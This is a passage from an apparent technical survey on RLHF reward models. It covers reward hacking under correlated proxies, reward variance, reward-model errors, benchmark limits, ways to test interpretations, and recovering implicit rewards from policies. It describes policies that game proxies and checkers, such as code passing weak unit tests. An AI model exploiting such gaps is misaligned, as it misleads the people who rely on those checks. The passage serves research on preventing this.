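Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking by this pattern. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy achieves. The example fits this definition, and its two rewards have a correlation of 0.80 under the reference policy. In one of the paper's own environments, a few automated cars regulate traffic among human drivers, and the proxy is average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds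 go with shorter commutes, but this stops being true once an algorithm optimises speed.

Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a learned reward that generalises well to new examples from its training distribution should satisfy their definition of a proxy. A policy can therefore still hack a reward that passes a preference test. They also prove that penalising a policy for moving away from the base policy can guarantee a lower bound on the change in true reward, and that the penalty must be stronger when the proxy correlates less with the true reward. Instead of the usual penalty, they recommend one based on the chi-squared divergence between the trained and base policies' distributions of situations and actions.

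The example assumes that training reaches the optimum, but real runs often don't. Shang, Strauss and colleagues prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) that, for a simple kind of policy, errors confined to improbable answers barely affect a training run of limited length. However, the probability their theorem permits for those answers shrinks exponentially with training time, so an error that is harmless in a short run can dominate a long one.

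### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still be a poor teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model's scores are for answers that the policy is likely to write. In the simplest policy, each answer y has its own adjustable number, a logit, which determines its probability. Without a penalty, training changes the logit at the rate

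π(y)·(r(y) − r̄),

where r̄ is the policy's current average reward. If all the likely answers score about the same, the bracket is close to zero and nothing moves.

Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often, and their true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. Model A scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, which is the right order. Model B scores them 0.5, 0 and 1, so it ranks one of the three pairs wrong. Training on B initially raises the best answer's logit 50 times as fast as training on A, and raises the average true reward 25 times as fast.

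Multiplying A's scores by 50 would fix this example, so Razin and colleagues put all the reward models in their experiments on a common scale. A model can still have low variance after this rescaling if its scores differ mostly among answers that the policy hardly ever writes. They prove that, as the variance falls, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, however accurate the model is.

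In their main experiment, ArmoRM supplied the true reward for training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. They compared reward models trained on different data with an artificial one that kept ArmoRM's order but squeezed its scores together:

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on existing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
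| Model trained on existing answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Correct order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned model worked better than training on the true reward. This advantage disappeared with longer training, because the true reward levels off sooner under learned models and may fall.

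After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was −0.40, but the minus sign means little because the comparison included only a handful of models, one of which was built to be accurate and slow. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the most effective reward model depended on the policy. Best-of-N sampling is an exception, since a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

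Shang and colleagues go further and show that some reward errors help training. Suppose a policy fully solves a problem 1 percent of the time, half-solves it 30 percent of the time and otherwise fails. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the average reward is 0.16. The half-solution's logit rises at 0.3·0.34 = 0.102 and the full solution's at only 0.01·0.84 = 0.0084, so training pulls the policy towards half-solutions. A reward model that wrongly scored half-solutions 0 would lower their logit instead. Shang and colleagues prove that attraction to mediocre answers can stall training for an arbitrarily long time.

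They used this theory to build accuracy measures that weight mistakes by the harm they cause. These measures usually predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

Benchmarks are useful for ruling out bad reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark all produced about equally good policies, while low-scoring reward models produced worse ones. But policies performed significantly worse when they and the reward model came from different base models, and in those cases even top-scoring reward models often didn't help. A report on a reward model is therefore incomplete without considering the policy it will train.

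### What would count as success

An interpretation that is useful for alignment should let researchers predict what a trained policy will do. "This model likes long answers" is too vague to be proven wrong. For a testable prediction, researchers would specify the starting policy, the penalty and the length of training, and predict, for example, that answers will grow from 200 to 300 words and start to include invented quotations. They would write this down before training, then compare it with the results of several runs and with the guesses of people who had seen only benchmark scores. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability researchers to make falsifiable and reproducible claims, and a written forecast like this meets both criteria.

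Interpretation should also find flaws that nobody had listed. Length, flattery and formatting are already on lists of known biases and are easy to test for. An open-ended search found the preference for triple spaces, which makes that finding a better sign of progress than another measurement of length bias. The planted-flaw test described earlier would convincingly demonstrate this ability if the flaws were of unfamiliar kinds.

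An interpretation of a reward model must hold for the unusual answers that optimisation produces. A researcher might conclude from ordinary answers that each heading adds 0.5 to the score, but that rule may fail at forty headings. To check, the researcher can settle on the rule before optimising a policy against the reward model, then test whether it predicts scores on the policy's answers as well as it did on ordinary ones. The robot arm that learned to spin would have failed this check.

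Evidence for an interpretation of a reward model should come from causal tests. Editing the supposed cause of a score should change the score by the predicted amount, and a policy trained on the edited reward should change its behaviour as predicted.

A good method should ignore differences that leave behaviour unchanged, such as the offset c(x). Two tests follow from *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The method should give the same report on rewards that differ numerically but rank all policies alike, and different reports on rewards that are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders. It should also give little weight to errors on answers that the planned training run will never reach.

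Finally, interpretation has to be more useful than the easier alternative of training a policy, or picking the best of many samples, and looking at the result. Gao and colleagues found that the relation between learned and gold scores was similar for both methods, so best-of-N sampling gives a fair preview of reinforcement learning. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking any repaired reward model with best-of-N sampling or a short training run, using at least two different starting policies.

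Interpreting a reward model could be worth the effort where sampling answers and reading them falls short. In the example above, the harmful answer appears among 16 samples for 1.6 percent of prompts, and among 1,000 samples for 63 percent. If its probability were one in a million, 1,000 samples would include it for only 0.1 percent of prompts. But if it scored 14 points above everything else, it would still make up more than half of the optimal policy's output at β = 1. Reading samples also fails when people can't recognise a bad answer, such as a long proof with a subtle error. For common and obvious faults, sampling and reading will usually be quicker.

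### A test that links the two

Nadaf proposes an experiment that would address the first of these demands directly, but he has not run it. It uses what he calls a distortion index. The user supplies a list of qualities, such as accuracy and politeness, and a set of test questions that each target some of them. A quality gets a high index value if the questions do a poor job of separating good answers from bad ones on it, on the theory that a policy under pressure will sacrifice whatever the evaluation doesn't measure.

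In the experiment, researchers would leave one quality out of a reward model's evaluation and compute the index. They would then train a policy against that reward model with proximal policy optimisation and check whether the predicted quality is the one that gets worse. Nadaf calls this the boldest test his library allows, and says that success would let the field predict faults rather than only detect them.

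If the researchers remove every question about accuracy, the index will almost automatically flag accuracy, so the first half of the test can hardly fail. One person should instead choose which quality to leave out, and another, who doesn't know the choice, should make the prediction from the reward model itself. The researchers should also train a second policy with the quality left in, to see whether that quality would have declined anyway. One success wouldn't prove much, because with five candidate qualities a guess is right 20 percent of the time. Three correct guesses in a row would happen by luck less than 1 percent of the time.

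Even a clear success would not help find unlisted flaws, because the index can only flag qualities on the user's list.

### Which reward to interpret

All these demands depend on having a reward model to examine, but developers also use rubric graders and automatic checkers. These categories overlap in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which Wu describes. A language model judges pairs of answers and an ordinary reward model learns from its judgments, so a bias in the reward model may come from the language model.

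Each source gives an auditor something different to examine:

| Reward signal | What an auditor can read | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | Almost nothing directly | What it rewards, and whether that holds for new answers |
| Rubric grader | The written criteria | Whether the grading model applies them as written |
| Automatic checker | The rule or the tests | Which wrong answers pass and which right ones fail |

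Shang and colleagues treat automatic checkers as imperfect proxies too, even though anyone with the code can read it. Checkers for maths usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread the final answer, and unit tests cover only some of the ways a program can fail. A sorting program that works only on short lists will pass if all the test lists are short. Finding such gaps takes the same adversarial search as finding flaws in a reward model, and that search doesn't use a network's activations. A rubric grader can have both problems, because its criteria can have gaps and the model that applies them can be biased.

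Outsiders can rarely do this for the most capable models. Nadaf notes that tools that need a model's weights, including his own, can't be used on the private reward models that frontier laboratories train with. Wu's survey catalogues published methods, and the mix used for a commercial model may be quite different. Outsiders can therefore learn how to audit rewards by studying open models, but they can't assume that a flaw in a Skywork model also exists in a laboratory's private one.

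The token search and the rewriting tests described earlier need only scores, not access to the weights, so a laboratory could let outside auditors submit answers and see the rewards without releasing the model. It could also state in its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing, which kinds of reward it used, how it audited them, and what it predicted about the policy from the audit. Nadaf suggests that developers run a fixed set of test pairs at regular intervals during training, with an alarm if the model starts to reward a bias it used to penalise.

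### Recovering a reward from a policy

If there is no reward model, or nobody outside can see it, researchers can try to infer a reward function from the policy, which is inverse reinforcement learning applied to a language model. This is still needed when there is no reward model, since Aouad and colleagues cite work that found the same rise and fall in quality under methods that optimise preferences directly.

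Given the probabilities of both the trained policy and its reference model, we can use the implicit reward formula to calculate directly how strongly training favoured one response over another. Suppose that on some type of request the reference model refuses 10 percent of the time and the trained policy 40 percent. The log-ratio is log 4 = 1.39 for refusing and log(0.6/0.9) = −0.41 for complying, so training favoured refusal by 1.79β. An outsider who doesn't know β can't calculate the size of this reward difference, but can compare the 1.79 with the corresponding figure for other requests.

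When only samples are available, a classifier can estimate the implicit reward. It is trained on equal numbers of answers from the two models to predict which model wrote each one. An ideal classifier's log-odds equal log(π/π_ref), which is the implicit reward divided by β, up to the usual offset. Laidlaw and colleagues use this kind of network to estimate how far a policy has moved from its base. But the classifier is a new network that researchers must interpret, with all the difficulties of an ordinary reward model. The method also needs samples from the reference model, which developers of closed models may not release.

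The recovered reward describes the policy, and it may differ from the reward that developers used. For example, the CoinRun agents were trained to reach a coin, but the reward recovered from them would be for running to the right. Someone would have to compare this with the original reward to tell whether the developers rewarded the wrong thing or the policy generalised badly from the right one.

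Researchers can test a recovered reward by training a fresh copy of the reference model on it and comparing the result with the original policy on prompts not used in the recovery. If the two behave alike, the recovered reward captures something general about what training changed. But recovering a reward requires a finished policy, so developers can't use this method to detect a bad reward before they have trained a policy on it.
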